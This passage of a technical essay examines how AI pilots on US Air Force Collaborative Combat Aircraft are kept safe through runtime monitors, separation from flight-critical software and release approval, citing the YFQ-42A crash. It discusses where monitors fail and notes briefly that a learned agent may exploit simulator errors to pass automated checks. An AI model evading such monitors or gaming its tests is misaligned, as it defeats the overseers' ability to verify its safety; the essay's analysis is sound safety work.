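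A needless recovery can get a jet shot down. Levelling out from a 30-degree dive at 5 g takes about 3.3 seconds, during which an opponent can predict the jet's path. An opponent who knows when the monitor takes over could force a recovery by driving the jet towards its minimum altitude. Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing monitor designs by how often they intervene, how much they change the command and how close to the limit they act. Engineers should measure these in simulated fights as well as in routine flying, because an AI pilot will spend more time near the limits in a fight.

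Even a necessary recovery may get the jet shot down in combat. Over flat ground, a radar antenna 10 m high has a line of sight to a jet at 60 m from about 45 km away. If the jet climbs to 600 m to avoid a hill, that distance grows to about 114 km. Ending a recovery in a holding circle is safe in peacetime, but within range of enemy missiles it makes the jet an easy target.

Engineers could give the jet several recovery manoeuvres and have it choose the one least exposed to known threats. This requires reliable information about where the threats are, so the problem of knowing the true state arises again. Engineers could also switch off ground-collision protection while a missile is approaching, but the AI pilot would then be without it during its most violent manoeuvres. It may be better to use a smaller safety buffer in combat and have an official accept the extra risk in advance. That is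 easier to justify when nobody is on board, provided the jet is not flying over people or close to crewed aircraft.

### Dangers that no flight limit describes

Some physical hazards are hard to turn into limits. The Have Leash filter cannot locate the leader's jet wash, although flying in this disturbed air for too long could make the jet lose control. The researchers instead wrote a simplified rule that the jet should stay at least 50 feet from the leader's path over the previous 60 seconds. They use the rule to train the network and rely on the safety pilot to watch for violations. With a more accurate model of the air, the rule could later become an enforceable limit.

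Limits are harder to set for decisions that require judgement. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu contrast collision avoidance, which has clear separation distances, with choosing where to land a helicopter on unprepared ground. They turned a US Navy checklist covering size, slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power into formal requirements. Software could choose its own landing spot within this "clearance envelope", but at the edge it would revert to fixed behaviour, such as abandoning the landing and holding at a set point. Four senior naval officers agreed that the resulting procedure was adequate if its assumptions were valid. But Costello and Xu acknowledge that those assumptions still contain judgement calls. For example, a rule to land only if the site is clear depends on recognising that the site is clear.

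A monitor that checks only flight-envelope quantities, such as height, speed, load and angle of attack, cannot detect that a jet is pursuing the wrong target, because those quantities can be identical whether the target is an enemy fighter or an airliner. Adding the target's identity to the monitor's inputs would help only as far as the identification was reliable. If one aircraft in 100 is hostile and an identification system is right 99 per cent of the time for both hostile and harmless aircraft, then on average half of the aircraft it labels hostile will be harmless. Separate rules can block weapons outside an approved area or require a person to confirm the target, but they do not limit how the jet flies.

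Poor tactics are even harder to monitor. An AI pilot might chase a decoy and leave the crewed fighter beside it unprotected, without approaching any limit. Whether the chase was a mistake depends on the enemy's intentions and on what happens next. Zheng and colleagues note that software cannot directly monitor a property that depends on future behaviour or on information unavailable at the time. A jet that follows a decoy can still be airworthy, so air forces have to judge an AI pilot's tactics through simulated fights and exercises.

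## Separating the AI pilot from the flight-critical software

Limits on height, speed and load can keep a jet in the air, but they cannot ensure that it chooses the right target or ignores a decoy. The US Air Force roughly separates flying from these decisions in the software for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Mission autonomy, the "AI pilot", decides where the jet goes and what it does there. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, moves the control surfaces and keeps the jet within its limits. Engineers can write requirements for flying, so they can assure flight autonomy by conventional methods even if the AI pilot is a neural network.

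The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned interface, carries messages between the AI pilot and the flight-critical software. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, the service wants to buy the best AI pilot from any company without depending on the firm that built the jet. The interface also helps with airworthiness because it gives engineers one place to check every request from the AI pilot.

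### One command from a fighter's cockpit

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, Anduril's CCA prototype, in flight. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level tactical orders, which the YFQ-44A's autonomy software carried out with manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Briefing slides in the US Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* call such orders "intent-based commands" and contrast them with the direct control of older remotely piloted aircraft.

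In a simplified example with invented numbers, the pilot orders the jet to intercept an aircraft to the north. Mission autonomy plans a course that begins with a 5 g turn and sends the request across A-GRA. Flight autonomy checks that the message is complete, recent and in the right units, then compares the request with what the jet can do at its present speed. General Atomics builds the other CCA prototype, the YFQ-42A. David Alexander, president of its aircraft division, described the principle in an interview for *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). Engineers put limits on the commands and then scale them with speed, which he said "gets really complicated".

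Part of the scaling comes from the wing, whose greatest lift rises with the square of the speed. The largest load that it can produce is

n_max = (V/V_s)²,

where V is the speed and V_s is the stall speed, the lowest speed at which the wing can hold the jet up in level flight. The table assumes a stall speed of 70 m/s and an airframe built for 7 g.

| Speed | Largest load the wing can produce | Limit on the command |
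|---|---|---|
| 100 m/s | 2.0 g | 2.0 g |
| 140 m/s | 4.0 g | 4.0 g |
| 250 m/s | 12.8 g | 7.0 g |

At 250 m/s, flight autonomy accepts the 5 g turn. At 140 m/s it limits the turn to 4 g, or slightly less to leave a margin, so the jet takes longer to turn. If the request would take the jet out of its permitted airspace, flight autonomy rejects it, holds a safe course and reports the rejection so that mission autonomy can plan again. It also needs a default for when no message arrives, such as flying a holding circle or returning home.

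An agent on the X-62A requested movements of the stick, rudder and throttle. If an AI pilot instead requests a turn or a course, software that engineers can specify does more of the flying, but the AI pilot has less fine control over the manoeuvre.

### What each side must prove

Flight autonomy has to keep the jet safe whatever the AI pilot requests. If S is the safe set, the requirement is

x ∈ S ⇒ f(x, F(x, m)) ∈ S for every message m,

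where F(x, m) is the command that flight autonomy sends to the control surfaces when it receives message m in state x, and f gives the jet's state one control cycle later. "Every message" includes wrong, contradictory and late ones, and no message at all. As in simplex, a proof would not depend on the unverified software, so it would hold for any company's AI pilot. Engineers cannot prove this for every state of a real jet. They can combine analysis of the limits with tests in which they send flight autonomy random and deliberately bad requests.

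Flight autonomy performs safety-critical functions, so it has to meet the software criteria in Section 15 of the airworthiness handbook. The US Air Force's 2022 advisory on learned software applies when that software supports a safety-critical function. A programme that proves its AI pilot is separate from the flight-critical software can argue that the pilot doesn't support such a function.

For that argument, the programme has to show that mission autonomy cannot overwrite the flight computer's memory, delay its calculations or reach the control surfaces by another route. It also has to show that flight autonomy never relies on the AI pilot for essential inputs, such as the height of the ground or the choice of a runway. Operational testers separately assess whether the AI pilot fights well.

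The airworthiness assessment covers more than the jet. Under the US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Airworthiness (AW)* (2020), a control station counts as part of an uncrewed system even if it is on another aircraft. The assessment therefore includes the equipment an F-22 pilot uses to direct a CCA. The communications network does not count as part of the system, but engineers must consider its delays, errors and dropouts.

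### Several AI pilots on two aircraft

Flight tests have shown that the interface works with programs from different companies. Collins Aerospace first put its AI pilot, Sidekick, on the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI put Hivemind on the YFQ-44A. According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the official page on the interface, each program has since flown on aircraft from both manufacturers. In one test, a ground operator sent commands to a YFQ-42A running Sidekick for more than four hours. A YFQ-44A also took off under Hivemind and switched in flight to Anduril's own program, Lattice. Northrop Grumman made a similar switch between Hivemind and its own Prism software on a test aircraft that is not one of the two CCA types.

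These flights are good evidence of compatibility but weaker evidence of safety. The companies presumably tried to send sensible requests, and accepting those shows little about how well flight autonomy protects the jet from dangerous ones. An authority would learn more from the number of requests that flight autonomy limited or rejected, and from flights on which engineers deliberately sent dangerous requests, as the human pilot did in the Guardrails tests. The published accounts include neither. The switch in flight did test whether flight autonomy could keep the jet steady while one AI pilot handed over to another, which matters for safety.

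The separation also let the Air Force choose its aircraft before its AI pilot. *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the service awarded production contracts for both jets on 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. The Air Force also chose six companies for a six-year pool of mission autonomy contracts. *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (Mehta and Marrow, 2026) names Anduril, Shield AI and Collins as the three still competing to supply the software for these first aircraft. An airworthiness authority can assess each jet and its flight autonomy before the Air Force chooses that supplier.

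In June, the Air Force planned to buy more than 150 CCAs by 2030. By September, it wanted at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). In October, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that General Atomics had brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it build CCAs faster.

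Testing has also become more demanding. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs In Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports Shield AI's claim that Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation on 26 October. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported on 2 December that a YFQ-42 had launched an air-to-air missile in an Air Force test. By then the Air Force was buying jets, choosing their software and testing both at the same time. Its slides state that "Schedule is sacred – Concurrency is expected".

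### The crash of 6 April 2026

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. The crash destroyed the jet but hurt nobody. The Air Force and the company stopped flying the type and reviewed the accident together. They traced it to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" (General Atomics, *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). The company changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the changes, and the YFQ-42A was flying again by 21 May.

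The YFQ-42A's autopilot was new. General Atomics' standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours, but Alexander told Trimble that it is for long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a fighter's autopilot, which can turn the aircraft sharply without overloading the airframe. "We've only got like 43 flights on that autopilot," Alexander said in June.

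The new autopilot works by inversion. It runs a mathematical model of the aircraft backwards, from the desired motion to the control-surface positions that should produce it. It also measures the result and corrects errors, but the accuracy of its first command depends on the accuracy of the model.

An error of 10 cm in the centre of gravity can matter in such a design. Suppose the jet has a mass of 5,000 kg, so the wing lifts with about 49 kN in level flight. If the true centre of gravity is 10 cm behind the point that the autopilot assumes, the lift produces an unplanned nose-up moment of

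49 kN × 0.1 m = 4.9 kN·m.

If the jet's resistance to pitching (its moment of inertia) is 20,000 kg·m², that pitching moment speeds up the nose's rotation by 14 degrees per second every second until the autopilot corrects it. A jet that has just taken off has little control power because it is slow, and it has little height in which to recover. These numbers are illustrative, because General Atomics has not published the size of its error or the motion that followed.

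### When the trusted software fails

The fault was in conventional flight software. *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) explains that the autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy that Shield AI and Collins were developing. A better AI pilot could not have corrected the calculation. The flight software is also supposed to protect the jet from the AI pilot's errors, so the scheme has no further backup if that software fails.

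A wrong weight can also stop the protection from working, even if it does not cause a crash by itself. In the earlier example, the jet could pull 4 g at 140 m/s. If it were 20 per cent heavier than flight autonomy calculated, the wing could produce only 3.3 g. Flight autonomy would still accept a request for 4 g, and the wing would stall. The reviewers did not report that this happened in April.

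The flight record gives little reason to trust a software layer just because people wrote it in the usual way. One loss in 43 flights is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate between one loss in about 1,700 flights and one in eight. If each flight lasted an hour, even the lowest rate in that range would mean about 59 losses per 100,000 hours, which is a high risk on the military scale. The calculation treats every flight as equally risky and describes the autopilot before its repair, though Alexander's figure may include some flights made after it. On any interpretation, the figure provides far less evidence than the older autopilot has, and that autopilot's 9.3 million hours come from a different design for a different kind of flying.

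The repair supports the separation more strongly than the crash undermines it. Reviewers found the faulty calculation, the company corrected it, and the authorities could judge the correction without evidence about any AI pilot. If the fault had been in a neural network that did all the flying, engineers might have had to retrain it, and the new version could have behaved differently in situations unrelated to weight.

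Anduril's jet kept flying during the pause. In early April, airmen from an experimental unit, who were not engineers or test pilots, flew it on several sorties from Edwards Air Force Base. Having two makers with their own flight software gives the Air Force some protection against a fault in either, but a shared AI pilot could make the same tactical error on both types of aircraft.

Engineers can also check the trusted layer with a separate measurement. During the take-off run, a jet's mass equals the net force on it divided by its acceleration. If 30 kN of net thrust accelerates the jet at 5 m/s², its mass is 6,000 kg. If the flight computer had calculated 5,000 kg from the fuel and weapons on board, it could stop the take-off. This check could miss some errors in the centre of gravity. To look for those, engineers could compare the loads on the nose and main wheels before the jet moves.

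The December missile launch was a useful test of this. An AIM-120 weighs about 160 kg, so the jet's weight and balance change when the missile leaves the bay, and the autopilot has to allow for this. One successful launch is little evidence of how often the calculation might go wrong with other loads.

### What "tailored airworthiness" can relax

The US Air Force slides list "Tailored Airworthiness" and "Risk tolerant flight test" among the programme's methods but do not define either. Engineers tailor the handbook's criteria to every aircraft. Some criteria do not apply when the cockpit is empty, but many others protect people other than the pilot.

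| Criteria | Whom they protect | On an uncrewed jet |
|---|---|---|
| Ejection seat, oxygen, cockpit displays | The crew | Not applicable |
| Backup flight-control hardware | The aircraft and people below | Engineers can accept less over an empty range |
| Response to a lost radio link | People below and other aircraft | More important, since no pilot can take over |
| Engine and weapon safety on the ground | Ground crew | No reason to relax |
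| Separation in formation | The crew of the fighter alongside | No reason to relax |

The US Air Force has lighter procedures than the standard one, but they suit CCA poorly. Its bulletin on uncrewed aircraft groups them by weight and puts the two heaviest groups, above 1,320 pounds, through the standard process. A drone in those groups can have a simpler assessment only if replacing it would cost less than $1 million and the approval covers only flight tests. Mehta and Marrow estimate a CCA's price at just under $30 million, based on an official's remark that it costs about a third as much as an F-35.

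The US Air Force's *Non-Standard Airworthiness Assessment* (2023) describes another procedure, which does not use a certification basis. Independent assessors go through the handbook's subsections, review whatever data exist and identify the hazards of the planned flights, but they do not check each criterion. This assessment leads to a special flight release, which the Technical Airworthiness Authority grants only by exception. The bulletin's examples are experiments that nobody expects to field and the first fielding of urgent capabilities. If the service does expect to field an aircraft, its designers must still allow for the criteria it will have to meet later.

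Neither bulletin mentions CCA, and both predate the 2025 edition of the Air Force's airworthiness instruction. The service wants hundreds of these jets, so "tailored" most plausibly means a standard assessment with a shorter list of criteria, and restricted flight releases until the evidence is complete.

### Risk to people on the ground

The place where a jet flies can change the danger to the public more than any improvement to its software. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

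expected deaths = losses of aircraft × area that each crash makes lethal × people per unit of area.

Suppose a prototype crashes 50 times per 100,000 flight hours, each crash kills everyone in an area of 1,000 square metres (0.001 km²), and the jet flies only over one kind of ground. The last column counts each expected death as one catastrophic mishap.

| Ground below | People per km² | Expected deaths per 100,000 hours | Risk level |
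|---|---|---|---|
| Desert range | 0.1 | 0.005 | Medium |
| Farmland | 10 | 0.5 | Serious |
| Town | 1,000 | 50 | High |

The same jet is 10,000 times more dangerous to the public over the town than over the range, so a flight release that confines it to the range can make up for much missing evidence. The public loses that protection when an air force moves the jet to an ordinary base with houses under the approach, even if the software has not changed.

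The risk to the jet stays the same however few people live below. The jet's price makes every loss catastrophic, so 50 losses per 100,000 hours is a high risk even over an empty desert. If the service wants to tolerate more crashes, an official has to accept them openly.

### Risk-tolerant flight test and who accepts the risk

After the April crash, Col. Timothy Helfrich, the acquisition executive for fighters, said the programme learns by "failing forward". The service told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it preferred to take risks in development and testing rather than in operations. This makes sense for an uncrewed prototype over a desert, where a crash costs money and reveals a fault before squadrons depend on the jet, but less so if production runs far ahead of testing, because the service may then have to fix the same fault in dozens of aircraft.

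Under the streamlined rules of April 2024, the service's acquisition executive signs once, before first flight, for a high risk such as the illustrative loss rate above, and reviews high risks at least once a year. The Department of the Air Force memorandum adds that airworthiness engineers continue to assess the design during the test campaign, but that their work should "inform, rather than interrupt" the campaign. It names the T-7 trainer and the MQ-9B drone as early users of the scheme, but not CCA.

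The programme executive officer, who for CCA would normally be Helfrich, decides whether to accept a serious risk. The same official is responsible for keeping to the schedule, which is described in the slides as sacred. The Technical Airworthiness Authority is therefore an important check, because it must see every serious or high risk before anyone accepts it and can withhold approval. The programme manager must also report any mishap in the most serious class to the airworthiness office within 24 hours.

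In September 2025 the Air Force's test centre allowed its chief engineers to issue flight releases for temporary test modifications that comply with the handbook, according to a Department of the Air Force memorandum. If a modification fails any section of the handbook, the centre's director of engineering must approve the release. This saves time on routine changes, but it would be a poor way to approve a new autopilot, because engineers might not recognise its errors as a failure to comply until the jet flew.

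### Britain and Sweden

In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) takes much the same approach. It advises designers to make AI components less critical, for example by adding safety monitors developed "using traditional techniques". The authority says it cannot yet prescribe a way to resolve AI's assurance problems without relying on the system's architecture. It recommends fixed models for early uses and wants safety cases to include the uncertainty in any numerical estimate of risk.

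British practice explicitly distinguishes danger to people from loss of the aircraft, which the American risk scale does not. For uncrewed aircraft outside its full certification process, the Military Aviation Authority bases the amount of scrutiny on the danger to second parties, such as ground crew, and third parties, such as the public. A jet whose failure would destroy only the jet itself can therefore face less scrutiny than one that flies over towns. Where the evidence for an AI component falls short, the authority suggests safety nets, manual overrides and "kill" switches. This is guidance for applicants, and approval of a particular aircraft would still depend on the evidence for that aircraft.

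In Sweden, Saab and the German company Helsing flew Helsing's AI agent Centaur on a Gripen E fighter in three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur manoeuvred the jet in practice combat beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire. On the last flight it flew against a real Gripen D. Saab designed the Gripen E to keep flight-critical software separate from tactical software, and says this is why it can add new functions quickly.

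The Gripen uses the same division as CCA, but in an operational fighter. Like the X-62A, it had a pilot who could take over, so its flights support permission to test an AI agent but not to remove the pilot. Saab's explanation of the architecture is also a manufacturer's account, and other authorities cannot learn from it what evidence the Swedish military accepted or what limits the military placed on the flights.

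### Dangerous commands within the limits

Critics of this division can object that an AI pilot can cause a disaster without exceeding a limit. Suppose a CCA flies at 250 m/s, 500 feet to one side of a crewed fighter, and mission autonomy requests a turn of 10 degrees towards it. The turn is gentle, and the speed and height are normal. But on its new heading the jet closes the gap at 250 × sin 10°, or 43 m/s, and reaches the fighter's path in about three and a half seconds. A series of acceptable requests could also take the jet so far from base that it runs out of fuel, or lead it to attack the wrong aircraft.

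The usual reply is to give flight autonomy more limits to enforce. Fuel is the easiest case. The jet can calculate how much it needs to get home from its present position, add a reserve, and turn back when only that much is left. A separation rule can stop the turn towards the fighter if flight autonomy receives the fighter's position from a source independent of the AI pilot. Like a safe set, both rules depend on where a command leads as well as on the command itself.

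Each added rule, though, makes the trusted software larger and dependent on more sensors. The April crash came from a weight-and-balance calculation, which is simpler than predicting another aircraft's path. If engineers keep moving judgements from the AI pilot into flight autonomy, they will eventually have to assure a second AI pilot. Protection against hitting a crewed fighter seems worth the extra complexity, because people's lives depend on it and engineers can state the rule as a distance. Engineers have no such number for the choice of target, so requiring a person's consent to each attack is a better safeguard than adding another limit to the autopilot.

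## Approving software that changes after fielding

The interface between an AI pilot and the flight-critical software should also make updates easier. According to Open Arsenal, developers can update an AI pilot independently of the aircraft's safety-critical software, and the Air Force wants to send new tactics to its whole uncrewed fleet at once. But an airworthiness approval applies to one documented configuration. A new enemy missile or jammer could make an AI pilot's tactics obsolete within weeks, so authorities need a way to approve updates quickly and still catch bad ones.

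### Frozen releases and learning in flight

Most learned software changes through new releases. Developers collect data, retrain the network on the ground, freeze its weights and send the result to the fleet. Every jet then flies the same network until the next release. A network that learns in flight adjusts its own weights, so the controller may have changed by the time the aircraft lands. Two jets that started with the same network would soon have different ones because they had flown different missions.

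Ordinary adaptation is not learning in this sense. For example, a flight computer that recalculates the jet's weight as fuel burns changes one number, and engineers have specified how the computer uses that number.

Current guidance mostly assumes frozen releases. EASA has concentrated on frozen weights, and Britain's Military Aviation Authority recommends fixed models for early uses. Under the U.S. Air Force bulletin *Modification Airworthiness, Relatedness and Reportability Determination* (2024), a modification can be any permanent or temporary change to an approved configuration, including its software. If every adjusted weight counts as one, a network that learns in flight could need a new assessment many times a second. A programme could argue that the learning algorithm is the approved item and the weights are not, but the bulletin gives no method for assessing such an item.

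For frozen releases, engineers have proposed four schemes, which differ mainly in what sends a release back to the authority.

| Scheme | What the authority approves | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-approval | One release | Every new release |
| Fixed envelope | The limits, the monitor and the backup | A change to any of these, to the aircraft or to its use |
| Agreed change plan | A list of permitted changes and the tests for them | A change outside the plan, or a failed test |
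| Automated evidence | One release, using evidence that software has assembled | Every new release, but each review should be quicker |

### Full re-approval of each release

Air Force engineers do not repeat the whole approval process for every modification. Under the bulletin, the chief engineer first decides whether the modification is related to airworthiness. A modification qualifies if engineers would have to verify compliance with any handbook criterion outside the sections on systems engineering and system safety. Engineers then list the credible hazards and rate the risks, without lowering the ratings for checks they have not yet done. If the worst risk is serious or high, the modification is "reportable" and goes to a higher authority. Engineers with delegated powers can handle the others. They may treat a lower-risk modification as reportable, but they may not treat a serious or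 high-risk one as non-reportable.

Whether a retrained network is a reportable change depends on what the network controls. A network that moves the control surfaces could destroy the jet, and engineers could rarely show that a new network's risk was below serious, so nearly every release would be reportable. A programme could argue that a new AI pilot behind A-GRA is unrelated to airworthiness, unless it sends new kinds of message or otherwise affects the flight-critical software. Someone with the right authority would still have to describe the change and sign the decision.

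Frequent releases also leave little time to collect evidence about each one. A fleet of 100 jets, each flying 300 hours a year, logs 2,500 hours a month. If no jet crashes in that month, the 3/T rule gives 95 per cent confidence only that the loss rate is below 120 per 100,000 hours, so the rate could still be in the worst band on the military scale. With one release a year, a full year without a crash would give the same confidence that the rate is below 10 per 100,000 hours. Developers who release monthly therefore have to rely almost entirely on evidence from before fielding.

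Delaying an update can also lead to lost aircraft. Suppose the enemy shoots down one jet in 50 sorties with the current AI pilot, and an update would halve that rate. At 20 sorties a day, a 30-day review delays the update for 600 sorties, and the enemy shoots down six more jets on average than it would have with the update. If the unreviewed update had a flaw that destroyed one jet in 1,000 sorties, it would destroy 0.6 jets on average over the same period. In wartime, a commander could reasonably use the update before the review was complete. In peacetime, no jets are lost to enemy fire during the delay, so the case for waiting is much stronger.

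The Air Force has shown that it can shorten the conventional process. The Department of the Air Force (2024) reported a 77 per cent improvement in the time for software updates on the T-7A trainer after applying part of its streamlined procedure for contractor-owned aircraft. It did not say how long the updates had taken before. The T-7A is a crewed jet without an AI pilot, so the figure does not show how quickly engineers could review a neural network.

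### Approving the envelope instead of the agent

The X-62A's operators already fly new agents without a long review of each one. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that during the December 2022 flights, engineers switched between ACE's agents and its own in minutes. AFRL's team could also update an agent with data from one flight and fly the new version within hours. An official from AFRL's project credited the safety trips and said the team made these changes "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues".

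The approval evidently covered the aircraft, the trips, the safety pilot and the test area, and did not depend on a particular agent. This is the best evidence that a fixed-envelope approval can work, but only for testing with a pilot on board. A few hours are enough to retrain an agent and run it in simulation, but not to learn much about its rare failures.

Under the test centre's 2020 instruction, the director of engineering had to approve any new flight release that a test modification needed. The Air Force Test Center (2025) removed this step for modifications that comply with the handbook by delegating authority to its chief engineers. The chief engineers first check whether the aircraft's existing release covers the modification. Reportable modifications still go through the process of the office responsible for that aircraft type.

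A learned controller is likely to fail part of Section 15, so this delegation would help least with the software that changes most often. The memorandum was also due to lapse on 18 September 2026 unless the centre first wrote the power into its permanent instruction.

A helicopter trial showed how much a fixed envelope depends on what its designers foresee. In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu analysed flights in which software chose where to land a UH-1 on unprepared ground. The envelope was based on the Navy's landing-site checklist. The software looked for a clear circle 10 m across, with another 10 m free of obstacles around it.

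The helicopter completed the task in controlled conditions, but the software lacked a pilot's judgement when it met unexpected kinds of obstacle, combined malfunctions or changing conditions. The flights also did not evaluate elevation or power, two of the six items on the checklist. An authority that approved this envelope and then allowed any software inside it would also have accepted these limitations and the two unevaluated items.

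### What a verified monitor leaves unchecked

Developers can change the primary controller without repeating the safety proof for the monitor, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. It does not follow that nobody has to check the new agent. The expected rate of losses is

losses per hour = a × m + u,

where a is the number of commands per hour that would destroy the jet if nothing stopped them, m is the share of those commands that the monitor misses, and u is the rate of losses from hazards that the monitor does not cover. Verifying the monitor limits m. Retraining the agent can change a and u, and sometimes m as well.

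The table starts with the earlier example of an agent that gives one dangerous command per 100 hours and a monitor that misses one in 10,000 such commands. It adds one loss per million hours from hazards outside the monitor's limits, such as the disturbed air behind another jet.

| Release | Dangerous commands | Share missed | Losses the monitor should prevent, per million hours | Other losses, per million hours | Total |
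|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 per 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reaches the limits ten times as often | 1 per 10 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Also reaches them in states where the monitor is weaker | 1 per 10 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Flies into disturbed air ten times as often | 1 per 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the second row, the losses that the monitor should prevent rise tenfold, and the total moves from serious to high on the military scale, although the monitor is unchanged. The third row could occur if the new agent tended to reach the limits upside down or at low speed, where engineers had tested the monitor less. In the last row, even a perfect monitor would leave ten losses per million hours.

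Engineers could avoid measuring a, the rate of dangerous commands, by assuming a pessimistic rate of one per minute. The monitor could then miss only one in 60 million to keep the losses it should prevent to one per million hours. Showing that by trial would take about 180 million recoveries without a failure, while the Auto GCAS tests included 1,670. A mathematical proof could support such a figure for a simple switch, but only if the sensors and the aircraft model were equally reliable.

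A verified monitor therefore reduces the review a new agent needs but does not eliminate it. Engineers still need to know how often the new agent triggers the monitor, in which states, and whether it has acquired dangerous behavior that the monitor cannot detect. They can measure the trigger rate in simulation. If the old agent triggered the monitor 100 times in 10,000 simulated hours and the new one triggers it 150 times in the same number of hours, the increase is about three times what chance would typically produce. The authority could reject the release or ask for an explanation.

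### A change plan agreed in advance

A programme could agree on such checks with the authority before fielding the aircraft. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts plans of this kind for medical devices that use machine learning. For an AI pilot, the plan might let developers retrain the same network on new data, provided that each release passes regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. A new sensor, a new weapon or a wider range of commands would fall outside the plan and need the authority's approval.

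Regression testing takes more work for a neural network than for ordinary code. When a programmer changes one function, engineers can trace which requirements the change affects and concentrate on testing those. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so engineers have to repeat all the tests.

A fixed set of tests also becomes less informative as developers reuse it. Suppose an unsafe network has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the developers train 20 such networks. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

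1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

The authority therefore needs some scenarios that the developers have never seen, and a record of how many networks they tried.

The closest Pentagon equivalent is in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, not airworthiness. It requires the programme manager to plan how to maintain the AI after fielding and to set the criteria that trigger new tests. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train each model, and which regression tests are required. Testers also keep an independent set of test data, which they do not share with the developers and which should grow over time.

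These rules supply much of what a change plan would need, but they do not allow a programme to field a release just because it passes the tests. The published accounts of the X-62A and CCA flights do not describe a change plan, so the scheme remains untested for AI-flown military aircraft.

### What testers must watch after fielding

The manual also sets duties for the time after an AI system enters service.

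| Duty | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Shifts in the input data, and changes in performance caused by updates or by those shifts |
| Record | Versions of the data and models, unexpected results, and each model's capabilities and limitations |
| Retest | Retrained models, and combat performance after changes in sensors, data feeds or threats |

Data drift is a shift in the input data, as when a network trained on infrared images of desert is first flown over snow. Testers must make it possible to detect drift promptly, and they must support ways of managing the fielded system, such as automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The YFQ-44A has switched between AI pilots in flight, which suggests that a CCA could load an earlier version quickly, although that version might not suit a new sensor or weapon.

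For an AI pilot with a monitor, the number of interventions would be worth recording because it reveals a change much sooner than crashes do. The fleet of 100 jets flies about 82 hours a day. It would have about 0.8 interventions a day with the original release in the table, and about eight with the release that reaches the limits ten times as often. Engineers could notice that increase within days. Even with the worse release, losses that the monitor should have prevented would occur only about once every three years.

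The manual concentrates on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures mature. This leaves a large gap for combat aircraft, because the manual does not cover agents like those on the X-62A. It also lets each programme decide how much drift or loss of performance should trigger a new test. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, the Pentagon's manuals set out what testers must do and its guidebooks explain how. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, and a separate guidebook from the Department of Defense (2026) covers autonomous systems.

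Drift monitoring could be least useful at the start of a war, when nearly everything the sensors detect may be new. If every jet reports drift on the same day, commanders cannot tell from the reports whether the AI pilot still works. Testers could prepare by measuring how performance falls as inputs move away from the training data, but only for changes they can simulate.

### Evidence assembled by software

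Engineers could also keep the full review and make it faster. DARPA set up its Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) programme to collect and assess evidence about software automatically. Its tools link requirements, code, tests and analyses, and help engineers build an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe. If a programmer changes one function, such tools could identify which test results are out of date and which parts of the argument depend on them.

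This approach suits conventional software better than a retrained network. A tool could quickly find the network's training data, simulator version and test results, but it could not supply the missing requirements or show that the tests covered enough situations. ARCOS is a research programme, not a route to approval, so the authority's engineers would still have to decide whether the argument was good enough.

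A trial with the X-56A, a drone that Lockheed Martin built in 2013, goes further by replacing physical tests with digital ones. *Lockheed, Istari partner to demonstrate digital aircraft certification* (Albon, 2024) reports that the Air Force awarded the software company Istari Digital $19 million for the work in 2023. Istari and Lockheed Martin planned to change the landing gear and cameras, replace obsolete parts, and obtain a flight release from models and simulations before building the modified aircraft. Will Roper, Istari's chief executive and a former head of Air Force acquisition, expected the release by the end of 2024. The companies would then fly the drone within a year to compare it with the models.

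In August 2025, Istari Digital (2025) announced another $9 million for the project and still described a digitally certified aircraft as a goal. The company reported a working system that automatically checks the drone's performance against its requirements, but it did not report a flight release.

Roper said the team had chosen modest changes to an existing aircraft so that people would believe the models. Engineers understand landing gear well and can measure the error in a model of it. A learned agent is harder to check. If it exploits an error in its simulator, automated checks run in the same simulator would approve the behavior faster without catching the error. A second simulator, built by a different team, would be a better check than more runs in the first.

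### Retraining while the backup flies

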